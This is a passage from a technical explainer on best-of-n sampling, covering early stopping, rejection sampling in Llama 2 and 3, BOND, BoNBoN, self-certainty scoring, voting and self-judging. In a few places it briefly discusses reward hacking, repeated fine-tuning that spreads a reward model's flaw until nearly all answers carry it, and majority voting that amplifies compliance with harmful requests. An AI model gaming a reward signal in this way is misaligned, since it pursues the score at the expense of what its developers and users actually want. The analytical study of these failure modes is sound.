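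Suppose an answer's value is its rank among the reference model's answers, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). When the best rank so far is u, one more sample raises it by (1 − u)²/2 on average. If a sample is worth generating only when this average gain is more than c, the best rule is "rewind-and-repeat", which generates answers until one has a rank of at least 1 − √(2c). For c = 0.0002, this threshold is 0.98. One answer in 50 passes, so the search takes 50 samples on average, and its result has an average rank of 0.99. Ordinary best-of-n needs 99 samples to reach the same average. Stopping early can therefore save almost half of the samples, but only if every answer's rank is known and the answers are generated one at a time.

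In practice, the software has to estimate the distribution of scores as it goes. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) do this from the top half of the scores seen so far in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*. They set the threshold toward the high end of its plausible range to avoid stopping too soon. They tested the rule on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. At medium to high quality targets, it needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than fixed best-of-n for the same quality, with the largest reduction at the strictest targets.

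*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that scores are Gaussian. It draws three answers, estimates the mean and spread of their scores, and updates both estimates after each new answer. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems, using a Skywork reward model and at most 32 answers.

| Language model | Best-of-32 | BEACON | BEACON's average number of answers |
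|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 32.0% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0% | 54.0% | 7.0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.0% | 94.2% | 5.5 |

For Llama, BEACON matched best-of-32 with half the answers. The larger savings came with a small loss of accuracy, and a smaller fixed n would also have saved answers at some loss. It is more useful to compare the methods at the same average number of answers, where BEACON was more accurate than fixed best-of-n. However, BEACON also tends to stop when the first answers are all equally bad, so it can miss a rare good answer to a hard prompt. Like the other rules here, it is meant to save samples, while the early stopping for mathematics problems is meant to prevent worse answers.

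BEACON can also draw answers in batches to save time. With batches of four, it ran 2.3 times as fast as when drawing one answer at a time, but the average number of answers rose from 15.8 to 17.2. With batches of eight, it ran 2.9 times as fast and the average rose to 19.4.

Jacobson and colleagues limit the search to two batches and count waiting time as a cost. After the first batch, the software calculates how much a second would help. If the best answer so far has rank u, N more answers raise the expected best rank by

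N/(N+1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N+1).

Twenty more answers add 0.153 when u is 0.80, but only 0.019 when u is 0.95. The software draws a second batch if this gain is worth the extra answers and the expected delay. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy, so the software is then more likely to stop.

With no penalty for delay, this method needed 10.1% fewer answers than best-of-40 for the same average rank. The reduction would have been 25% if the true ranks were known, so having to estimate them lost more than half of the possible benefit. Drawing answers one at a time with known ranks would have needed 48.75% fewer answers.

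The researchers then simulated different kinds of delay. When every batch took equally long regardless of size and delay was weighted heavily, the method saved almost nothing, since a developer might as well generate all the answers at once. When delay grew in proportion to batch size and one second counted as much as 100 answers, the method reduced the weighted total of answers and delay by 28%, compared with 10% for a version that ignored the measured delay. Jacobson and colleagues have not tested the method on a live server.

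### Cheaper scoring

In the example of 64 answers, the reward model accounts for half of the arithmetic and uses 16 GB of memory. A smaller one can sometimes work as well. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) compares Skywork reward models in a system that uses scores to decide which answers to mathematics problems are reliable. A model with 3 billion parameters was about as accurate as two models with 8 billion and cut scoring time by a factor of 1.9 to 2.3.

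A language model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while generating an answer, contain information about whether its reasoning is correct. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) introduces SWIFT, a small scorer that reads these values directly. SWIFT selected better answers than the reward models in the comparison, with less than 0.005% of their parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, that would be under 400,000. Because SWIFT needs access to the hidden states, developers cannot use it with another company's model if they can only request text from it.

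## Llama 2 and its successors: training a model on its best samples

A developer can also use best-of-n during training instead of at every query. The developer runs it on a large set of training prompts and fine-tunes the language model on the winning samples, so that a single answer from the new model resembles a winning sample. Lambert calls this procedure rejection sampling. Fine-tuning uses the same loss as for human-written examples, and the developer can repeat the procedure with the new model.

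One variant keeps the highest-scoring answers in the whole collection instead of the best answer to each prompt. In an example from Lambert with five prompts and four answers to each, the top five answers include two to one prompt (scoring 0.9 and 0.7) and none to another, whose best answer scores 0.6. This variant tends to favor easy prompts. It also needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which reward models don't guarantee.

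### Five rounds of Llama 2

Meta used the procedure for Llama 2-Chat, the chatbot version of the open-weight models it released in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions, V1 to V5. Annotators compared answers throughout, so each round could use a better reward model as well as newer candidates. Only the largest, 70-billion-parameter model generated candidates. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on its highest-scoring answers, so they learned from answers they might rarely have generated themselves.

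Meta doesn't specify the number of samples, K, in its description of the procedure, but its charts run from 1 to 100 samples per prompt. As the number grew, the median score stayed flat while the best score kept rising. Meta treats the gap between them as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. If scores are Gaussian, the expected gap is 1.54 standard deviations with 10 samples, 2.04 with 30 and 2.51 with 100, so 10 samples provide about 60% of the gain from 100.

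Meta got the best scores at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, well above the 0.7 to 1.0 that Lambert recommends. The best temperature changed during training, so Meta had to keep adjusting it. A likely reason is that training a model on its best samples makes its answers more alike, and a higher temperature restores some of the variety.

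Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 63.2% of the pairs in Meta's own helpfulness test. It was better at removing bad answers than at ordering good ones, since its accuracy was 80.7% when annotators had rated one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

Through V3, Meta trained each version only on top-scoring samples from the version before it. The models improved overall, but some abilities got worse. V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. A skill can fade under this method if few of the selected samples show it. Meta then added top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds to the training set and reports, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem.

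Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling for reinforcement. After that, it applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced, then sampled again. *Llama 2* contrasts the two methods in terms of breadth and depth. Rejection sampling compares many answers to each prompt but draws them all from one fixed model. PPO draws one answer per prompt and updates the model after each batch, so later answers come from an updated model. Meta ran 200 to 400 PPO iterations with 512 prompts each. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, for a total of 18 to 37 hours.

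Measured by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after V3, before Meta introduced PPO. The lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, but the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. These results don't isolate the effect of training on the best samples, because the human data and the reward models were also improving.

### Llama 3 and selection by correctness

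For Llama 3, Meta typically drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The answers usually came from the best model of the previous round, or from whichever model was best at a particular skill. The selected answers and synthetic data for specific skills made up most of the fine-tuning data. Meta also adopted PagedAttention, which wastes less memory by storing the key-value cache in small blocks. This and related changes more than doubled the speed of rejection sampling.

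*LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes the step later in training, after reinforcement learning has stabilized. Developers generate many answers, filter them for correctness, clarity and other qualities, and mix those that pass with existing examples for another round of supervised fine-tuning. The combined set often has about 800,000 examples.

Selecting samples by checking their correctness avoids the reward model's errors, but it has its own weaknesses. With 16 samples, a problem the model solves 5% of the time has a 56% chance of yielding at least one correct answer, and a problem it solves 1% of the time has only a 15% chance. Many of the hardest problems therefore drop out of the training set. A program that checks only the final answer will also accept samples that reach it through faulty reasoning.

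Outsiders still know little about which details matter when selecting samples with a reward model. Lambert is puzzled that nobody has published a fully open reproduction, and suspects that training the reward model involves subtle tricks.

### What repeated rounds aim at

Fine-tuning on winners pushes the model toward the best-of-n distribution, in which an answer of rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact version for a finite set of answers, assuming a fixed order that breaks ties. Let p≤ be the share of the reference model's answers that are no better than answer y, and p< the share that are worse. Their formula simplifies to

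π_BoN(y) = p≤ⁿ − p<ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that no candidate beats y. The second is the probability that every candidate is worse than y, in which case y is not in the pool.

Repeating the procedure for M rounds is equivalent to a single round with n^M candidates, provided that the reward model stays the same and the language model learns each round's distribution perfectly. After one round, the probability that an answer has an original rank below u is uⁿ. The best of n such answers has a rank below u with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, the same as for best-of-n². Ten rounds of best-of-2 would therefore produce the same distribution as best-of-1,024 with only 20 samples per prompt.

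### BOND

BOND, a method from Google DeepMind, uses this shortcut. Its loss combines two measures of how far the model π is from the best-of-n distribution.

- The forward divergence, KL(π_BoN‖π), is large if the model gives little probability to answers that best-of-n would return. Reducing it amounts to fine-tuning on winners, as Meta did.
- The backward divergence, KL(π‖π_BoN), is large if the model writes answers that best-of-n would rarely return. Reducing it amounts to reinforcement learning in which the reward is log u and the KL penalty has strength β = 1/(n−1).

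The second equivalence follows from the known optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), up to a constant. With these values, the multiplier is uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm penalizes bad answers especially heavily. Moving from rank 0.01 to 0.5 raises the reward by 3.9, while moving from 0.5 to 0.99 raises it by only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this heavy penalty and the use of ranks instead of scores make reward hacking less likely.

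They give the two divergences equal weight, which reduced both in a summarization experiment with n = 8. It also raised the ranks of the model's answers about as much as using the backward divergence alone, while using the forward divergence alone did worse.

The practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly imitates best-of-2. For each prompt, it draws one answer from the model in training and two from an "anchor", whose weights are a moving average of the model's past weights. The model learns to imitate the better of the two anchor answers. The model's own answer gets a penalty of log 16, or 2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and no penalty otherwise. This value gives a median answer the right reward on average, because such an answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, and a quarter of −log 16 is log 0.5. The target improves as the anchor does, and the developer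 never has to choose a final n.

On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE with any of four penalty strengths. REINFORCE is a simpler relative of PPO. The best J-BOND model also solved 54.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 45.4% for the best REINFORCE model. Google used J-BOND to train several open-weight models, including Gemma 1.1 and RecurrentGemma.

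### BoNBoN and the comparison with real best-of-n

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) also trained a model on an answer that best-of-n discards. They had a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model write eight answers to each prompt, then trained it on the best and the worst.

One part of their loss makes the best answer more probable, as in Meta's procedure. The other part concerns the ratio between the best answer's probability and the worst's. Under best-of-n, the logarithm of this ratio rises by (n−1) · (log u_best − log u_worst). The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n answers and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so the average rise is

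(n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)),

or 18.15 for n = 8. The loss is the squared difference between this target and the rise in the trained model. Because the target follows from n, the developer has no penalty strength to tune, only the balance between the two parts.

Neither part worked as well alone. Imitating the best answers brought only a marginal improvement. Training on the ratio alone let the model make both the best and the worst answer less probable, as long as the worst one's probability fell more. Very long answers tended to become more common instead.

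In theory, best-of-8 beats a fresh answer 88.9% of the time. The BoNBoN model trained on dialogues won about 85% of the time, roughly what best-of-6 would achieve. DPO and a related method could reach a similar win rate, but nearly doubled the average answer length. The same reward model ranked the training answers and judged the results, so these win rates do not measure what people would prefer.

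A model can also have a high win rate against a weak model and still give bad answers. The original model's answer to a question about the shape of the world was that it is "most commonly viewed as flat". The trained model's answer was that it is "flat to a great extent", with the caveat that scientists no longer accept this.

In other experiments, models trained to imitate best-of-n also performed slightly worse than best-of-n itself. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) use PPO to reduce only the backward divergence. In their first experiment, the models wrote movie reviews and a classifier rewarded positive ones. The trained model came close to best-of-n but did not match it. A later version of the paper adds a summarization task, on which best-of-n was again the most effective method and the trained model came closest to it.

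In theory, however, fine-tuning is sometimes better than best-of-n. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues compare fine-tuning on good answers with training a reward model for best-of-n, using strings of bits in place of text. If the language model can represent the ideal behavior, fine-tuning learns faster because it handles long answers better. If it can't, the better method depends on how the model falls short.

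### Training a model for later selection

A developer can also train a model on its best samples and then run best-of-n on its new answers. If the model had learned best-of-10 perfectly, choosing the best of ten answers from it would be equivalent to best-of-100 on the original model. In practice, training tends to make answers less varied, which may be one reason why best-of-n and reinforcement learning added little to each other in WebGPT.

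The method in Google's *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* avoids some of this loss by training the model for the result after selection. With oracle selection, which picks a correct answer whenever one is sampled, the objective becomes a success rate of 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of solving the problem in one attempt. A small increase in p raises this success rate by n(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much.

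| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Value of a small increase, one answer | Value of a small increase, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 23 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.00000001 |

Training for best-of-32 therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves, where unusual attempts are valuable. It barely rewards greater consistency on problems the model already solves half the time. Such a model may do worse than an ordinary one if the developer later generates only one answer.

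### Training in the reward model's mistakes

Repeated rounds can also amplify the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every answer without the flaw. The table shows how common the flaw becomes if the model learns to imitate best-of-10 sampling perfectly in each round and the reward model never changes.

| Rounds | Equivalent n | Share of answers with the flaw |
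|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 5 | 100,000 | over 99.9% |

After one or two rounds, a developer could easily miss the flaw. Collecting new comparisons between rounds gives annotators a chance to notice it, and the next reward model can learn from those comparisons. Meta also checked its models with a separate reward model trained on public data. It saw no sign that its own reward models' scores were diverging from human preferences, and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped.

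With ordinary best-of-n, a developer can correct a reward model's mistake by replacing the reward model. After fine-tuning on the best samples, the language model has learned the mistake too, so the developer has to return to an earlier version, score its candidates again with the new reward model and repeat the fine-tuning. Saved candidates from the first round can be reused, but those from later rounds came from a model that had already learned the mistake.

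One advantage of training on the highest-scoring samples is that people or programs can inspect them and remove bad ones before they affect any user, whereas best-of-n sends each one to a user immediately.

### When training becomes cheaper

To compare the costs, take the arithmetic needed to generate one answer as the unit. Scoring an answer with a reward model of the same size costs about one more unit, and fine-tuning on an answer costs about three. For n = 16:

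| Step | Cost in units |
|---|---|
| Best-of-16, per query | 32 |
| Trained model, per query | 1 |
| Generating and scoring 16 answers, per training prompt | 32 |
| Fine-tuning on the winner, per training prompt | 3 |

With 100,000 training prompts, one round costs 3.5 million units. The trained model saves 31 units per query, so training becomes cheaper after about 113,000 queries. For P prompts, the general formula is

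break-even = P · (2n + 3) / (2n − 1).

The fraction is close to 1 unless n is very small, so the break-even point is roughly the number of training prompts. Five rounds raise it to about 565,000 queries, which a service with a million queries a day handles in 14 hours. For a test on 1,000 prompts, best-of-16 takes less than a hundredth of the compute of one round of training.

The calculation assumes that one answer from the trained model is as good as the best of 16. If it is only as good as the best of 10, the fair comparison is with best-of-10, and one round breaks even after about 184,000 queries. Failed runs raise the break-even point more. A team that needs 20 complete attempts at five rounds breaks even after about 11 million queries, and it has to train again whenever it wants the model to reflect a new reward model.

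## Self-certainty: choosing an answer without a reward model

Nearly every method so far has depended on a reward model, which adds costs and makes errors on unfamiliar tasks. For many languages and specialist fields, nobody has collected the comparisons needed to train one.

On an unfamiliar task like chess, whether a reward model selects better answers than a majority vote can depend on which model generated them. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had GPT-5.2 suggest eight moves in each of 300 positions from grandmaster games, and a chess engine scored the selected moves in pawns (higher is better). Moves selected by a leading Skywork reward model averaged 1.67 pawns, while the moves GPT-5.2 suggested most often averaged 1.87. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reward model did better, averaging 0.11 compared with 0.03 for the most common move.

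### Scoring a model's confidence

When a few of the possible next tokens have nearly all the probability, a language model is in a loose sense certain how to continue. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, turn this into a score for a whole answer. It averages how far each next-token distribution lies from a uniform one, in which all tokens are equally probable:

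self-certainty = −(1 / (T·V)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢⱼ).

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the model's vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. At each position, the formula gives the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the model's distribution.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words. The table compares self-certainty with two older measures: the log-probability of the chosen word (here the first) and entropy, which is high when probability is spread out.

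| Probabilities of the three words | Self-certainty | Log-probability of the first word | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.07 | −0.69 | 1.03 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.51 | −0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.8, 0.19, 0.01 | 1.06 | −0.22 | 0.54 |

A two-word answer drawn from the second and third distributions has a self-certainty of (0.07 + 0.51)/2 = 0.29. The first word has the same probability in the last two rows, but self-certainty doubles because it depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely words are. The formula does not use the word that the model picks.

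Real vocabularies can have more than 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them implausible at any point, so real scores are much higher. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B had to work out the price of 16 glasses when every second glass costs 60% of the full price. A correct solution scored 17.81, while one that reduced the price again with every glass scored 17.13.

The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces these distributions anyway. But like SWIFT, it doesn't work with models that return only text.

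### Votes, similarity and self-judging

In self-consistency, each candidate's reasoning ends in a final answer, and the most common answer is returned. The method needs only the text, but final answers have to match exactly, so it cannot choose among essays or programs.

Minimum Bayes risk selection can handle answers that are all different. It returns the candidate y with the highest average similarity to the others,

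(1/n) · Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ),

where u might count shared words, or might be a judge model's rating of y with yⱼ as the reference answer. If u is 1 for matching final answers and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as a vote. The regularized best-of-n of Jinnai and colleagues adds such a similarity bonus to a reward model's score.

The language model can also evaluate its own candidates. In universal self-consistency, it picks the candidate that agrees best with the majority. In self-judging, it rates or ranks the candidates for correctness or another quality.

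Kang and colleagues combine self-certainty with voting by adapting the Borda count, a ranked voting method. They sort the n candidates by self-certainty, from highest to lowest, and the candidate in place r gives (n − r + 1)^p votes to its final answer. With p = 0 this is a plain vote, and with a very large p the candidate with the highest self-certainty always wins.

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:05, and a model calculates five times how long the journey takes. The scores and ratings are invented.

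| Candidate | Reasoning | Minutes | Self-certainty | Average gap to the others (minutes) | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 to 12 is three hours, plus 25 minutes | 205 | 17.2 | 37.5 | 4 |
| B | Same as A | 205 | 16.6 | 37.5 | 4 |
| C | Two hours to 11:40, plus 25 minutes | 145 | 16.9 | 42.5 | 9 |
| D | 12:05 minus 9:40 is 2:65 | 185 | 16.2 | 32.5 | 2 |
| E | 20 minutes, two hours and 5 minutes, added wrongly | 135 | 17.6 | 50 | 5 |

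Self-consistency returns 205 minutes, the only answer that appears twice, and universal self-consistency should do the same. Self-certainty picks E. If similarity is measured by the gap in minutes, minimum Bayes risk selection picks D, the median. Self-judging picks C, the correct answer, but only because the invented ratings are good. In the ranked vote, 205 minutes beats 135 by 6 votes to 5 when p = 1, but 135 wins by 25 to 20 when p = 2.

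### Results as n grows

Kang and colleagues first compared confidence measures on recent mathematics problems, with up to 64 answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Only self-certainty kept improving at 32 and 64 answers. The other measures leveled off or declined after 16, and they tended to favor long answers. Perplexity, which is based on log-probability, also favored answers that never reached a conclusion, often because they were repetitive.

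The next table compares selection methods on MATH, GSM8K and CRUXEval-O, which tests whether a model can predict a program's output. Each cell gives the accuracy for n = 8 and then n = 64. The method in the first row picks the first candidate with a readable final answer.

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 49.1%, 49.1% | 82.1%, 82.1% | 42.9%, 42.9% |
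| Universal self-consistency | 54.7%, not reported | 87.3%, 85.7% | 43.8%, 41.3% |
| Self-certainty | 54.6%, 56.7% | 87.3%, 88.9% | 45.4%, 45.8% |
| Plain vote | 58.6%, 63.4% | 89.4%, 91.0% | 47.6%, 50.4% |
| Ranked vote (p = 0.3, then 1.2) | 59.0%, 64.1% | 89.6%, 91.0% | 47.9%, 50.9% |

Plain voting beats self-certainty throughout, and on MATH its lead grows with n. The ranked vote improves on plain voting by at most 0.7 points, using values of p that may not suit other models. Universal self-consistency gets worse with more candidates, possibly because a small model is bad at comparing 64 long answers at once. Averaging is a poor way to combine voting with self-certainty, since one candidate with very high self-certainty can outweigh any number that agree on another answer. When the software returned the final answer whose candidates had the highest average self-certainty, accuracy on MATH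 fell to 32.9% at n = 64.

Kang and colleagues say that self-certainty improves with n much as reward models do, but they did not test a reward model. Guan and Du compared plain voting with the Skywork reward model, using eight candidates from each of three language models on four tests with exact answers. The reward model was more accurate in seven of the twelve combinations of language model and test, voting was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. The differences were mostly small, so neither method is clearly better at n = 8.

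### Stopping once the answers agree

A vote often has a clear winner long before the last sample, so *Escape Sky-High Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) draws answers in small batches called windows. If all the answers in a window match, the method stops and returns that answer. Otherwise it keeps drawing windows up to a set maximum number of samples, then takes an ordinary vote.

Sampling ends when all w answers in a window agree, which happens with probability Σ P(a)^w if the model gives answer a with probability P(a). With windows of five and a maximum of 40 answers, sampling ends after about 8.5 answers on average if the model gives one answer 90% of the time and its other answers are scattered. The average is about 30 if it gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. With larger windows, sampling is unlikely to stop on an answer that isn't the model's most common one. Such an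 answer has a probability of at most one half, so it fills a given window of eight with probability at most 1/256.

The experiments used older models. The last column gives the accuracy of a plain vote with about as many samples as early stopping used on average.

| Model and test | Full vote | Early stopping | Smaller plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 89.3% (40 samples) | 89.3% (8.0) | 89.1% |
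| GPT-4, MATH | 60.3% (64) | 60.3% (42.4) | 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 85.7% (40) | 85.7% (14.7) | 84.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH | 7.7% (64) | 7.7% (62.5) | 7.7% |

Early stopping cut the number of samples by 80% for GPT-4 on GSM8K, but by only 2% for Llama 2 on MATH, where its answers rarely agreed. A vote over a smaller, fixed number of samples achieves much of the same saving and loses less than a point in these cases.

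### Filtering by confidence

Averaging confidence over a long solution can hide a short stretch where the reasoning breaks down. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which instead measures confidence over parts of a solution, such as its last 2,048 tokens, using only the most probable tokens at each position. DeepConf can then keep the most confident 10% or 90% of solutions and take a vote weighted by confidence.

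The table shows results with 512 solutions per problem on three mathematics competitions from 2025, using confidence over the last 2,048 tokens.

| Model and competition | One answer | Plain vote | Top 90%, weighted | Top 10%, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
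| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO | 78.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |

Keeping only the top 10% brought a large gain in the first case and losses in the last two. Fu and colleagues warn that such a small group can contain a higher share of the model's confident mistakes. HMMT has 30 problems, so the 4-point loss is about one problem.

DeepConf can also save computation. It first generates 16 complete solutions and uses their confidence to set a threshold. It then stops any later solution as soon as its confidence over a 2,048-token stretch falls below that threshold, and stops sampling altogether when one answer has a large enough share of the vote. This cut generated tokens by up to 84.7% compared with a full vote, while accuracy stayed the same or improved.

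### Models that compare their own candidates

In recent work on self-judging, the model compares candidates instead of rating each one separately. In *V_1* (2026), a model compares its own solutions in pairs, which raised accuracy on a set of hard problems from 40.2% for single answers to 63.9%.

Guan and Du use a knockout tournament. In each match, five copies of a judge model compare two candidates, with each copy judging one aspect, such as logical soundness. Each copy sees the pair in both orders because judges tend to favor one position. When GPT-5-mini judged its own answers this way, it got 64.7% of AIME problems right, compared with 53.3% for voting. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose only from 88.0% to 90.0%. With eight candidates, the tournament takes 70 judge calls per question, and voting received no extra samples to compensate.

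Judging separate aspects worked better than repeating a general judgment. When GPT-5-mini judged answers from GPT-5.2, the method reached 82.7% on AIME, while five general judgments of which solution was better reached 69.3%.

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler method called SCORPIO. It shuffles the candidates into groups of four, has the model rate each group together, repeats this with new groups and averages the ratings. With 128 candidates, it was 2 to 7 points more accurate than the best alternative on mathematics and puzzles and about equal on code. They also used it to drop weak solutions before they were finished. There it matched DeepConf on AIME problems and beat the strongest alternative by 10 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

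More rounds of rating stopped helping well short of perfect selection. Across six combinations of model and test, accuracy leveled off an average of 14.3 points below oracle selection. To explain this, Buvanesh and colleagues consider a wrong candidate that outranks a correct one with probability p. They split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is bias and the second is inconsistency. If p is 0.3, bias is 0.09 and inconsistency is 0.21. If p is 0.9, bias is 0.81 and inconsistency is 0.09. Averaging more ratings removes inconsistency. This corrects the pairs that the model usually ranks correctly, but makes it rank the others wrongly almost every time. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the remaining error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, still ended 9 points below oracle selection when it chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks.

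### When the typical answer is wrong

Voting works best when correct solutions agree on one answer and wrong solutions give many different ones. On one HMMT problem in the same study, most of the wrong solutions agreed. The problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. Of 128 solutions, 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576 because they assumed that the numbers were greater than 1. At those rates, a single solution is right 35% of the time, a vote among 25 about 18%, and a vote among 128 about 2%.

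Comparing candidates helped here. When the model rated one of the wrong solutions alone, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 tries. In random groups of four, the same solution got a 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 tries. In an example with both answers in the group, the model identified the false assumption. A different judge can also help. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's solutions, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. Some of this gain probably comes from GPT-OSS-20B being more capable.

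Different models can share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Agreement is also a poor guide to whether an answer can be trusted. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 samples on difficult science and mathematics questions. In one set of results on the science questions, a model's samples mostly agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with panels of AI judges, whose shared errors make a consensus look stronger than it is. It proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges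 that tend to make the same errors.

A related weakness is that confidence scores seem to reflect fluent wording more than sound logic. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) shuffled the steps of solutions before scoring them, and in another test hid earlier steps from the model that computed the scores. These changes usually had little effect on which answers self-certainty and similar measures selected. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that when a model uses software tools, self-certainty can give low scores to correct but unusual commands.

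Training a model to increase its self-certainty optimizes that score even more strongly than using it to choose among answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) constructs a case in which such training first raises accuracy and then lowers it, much like overoptimization of a reward model.

Typicality is an even worse guide to values such as harmlessness. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 70% of its samples. If software classifies 25 samples as compliance or refusal and follows the majority, it complies about 98% of the time. The 25 samples almost always include a refusal, which a reward model trained to prefer refusals could select. The experiments by Kang, Li and Fu and their colleagues covered reasoning and code, so they don't show whether the gains extend to harmlessness.

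### Open-ended answers

On programming tasks, where voting is impossible, Kang and colleagues found that choosing by self-certainty beat a single temperature-zero answer with both language models they tried, and that it improved as n grew. Universal self-consistency did worse than a single answer with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but better with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

*Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tested methods for selecting an answer on varied user requests. Five Llama models each wrote 30 answers per request, and GPT-4o compared the selected answers with GPT-4's. Some of the methods used Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade answers. The table shows the average change in win rate compared with a single temperature-zero answer.

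| Selected answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Longest | −3.5 |
| Most similar to the others in overall meaning | −1.4 |
| Most similar to the others in wording (ROUGE) | +1.3 |
| Highest Prometheus rating on its own | +1.7 |
| Highest average Prometheus rating with the others as references | +3.6 |

Selecting answers by counting shared words, which requires no judge, did almost as well as best-of-30 with Prometheus. Prometheus helped about twice as much when it compared each answer with the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges grade better with a reference, and that averaging many ratings reduces the effect of individual errors. The gains were larger for writing than for mathematics and code. However, comparing every answer with every other takes 870 ratings instead of 30. Training the model with DPO on the best and worst answers by this measure removed the extra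 computation for each prompt. After three rounds, single answers from a 13-billion-parameter model won 15.3% of comparisons, compared with 8.2% before training and 13.6% with selection alone.

For questions with short, exact answers, voting can replace a reward model if the language model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. A developer can check this on a few hundred questions with known answers, without any preference data. When answers cannot be counted as votes, comparing candidates usually works better than picking the most confident one, if the budget allows the extra calls.

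Tone, politeness and harmlessness are harder to select for, because what people want may differ from what the model usually writes. Self-judging comes closest to replacing a reward model for these qualities, since its instructions can name them. Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness to their tournament and gave it three votes. The selected GPT-5.2 solutions to AIME problems became 16% shorter, and no setting they tried reduced the number of correct answers by more than three on either mathematics test. Length is easy to measure, but a developer still needs people to compare answers to find out whether a model's judgments of politeness or harm match those of its users.

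## Chai and Nextdoor: best-of-n in consumer products

A company with a popular product can learn what users want from how they behave, without paying people to compare answers. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, and Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, both trained reward models on user behavior and published results from live use. Chai used best-of-n to choose chat messages, and Nextdoor used it to choose email subject lines.

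### Four candidates for every message

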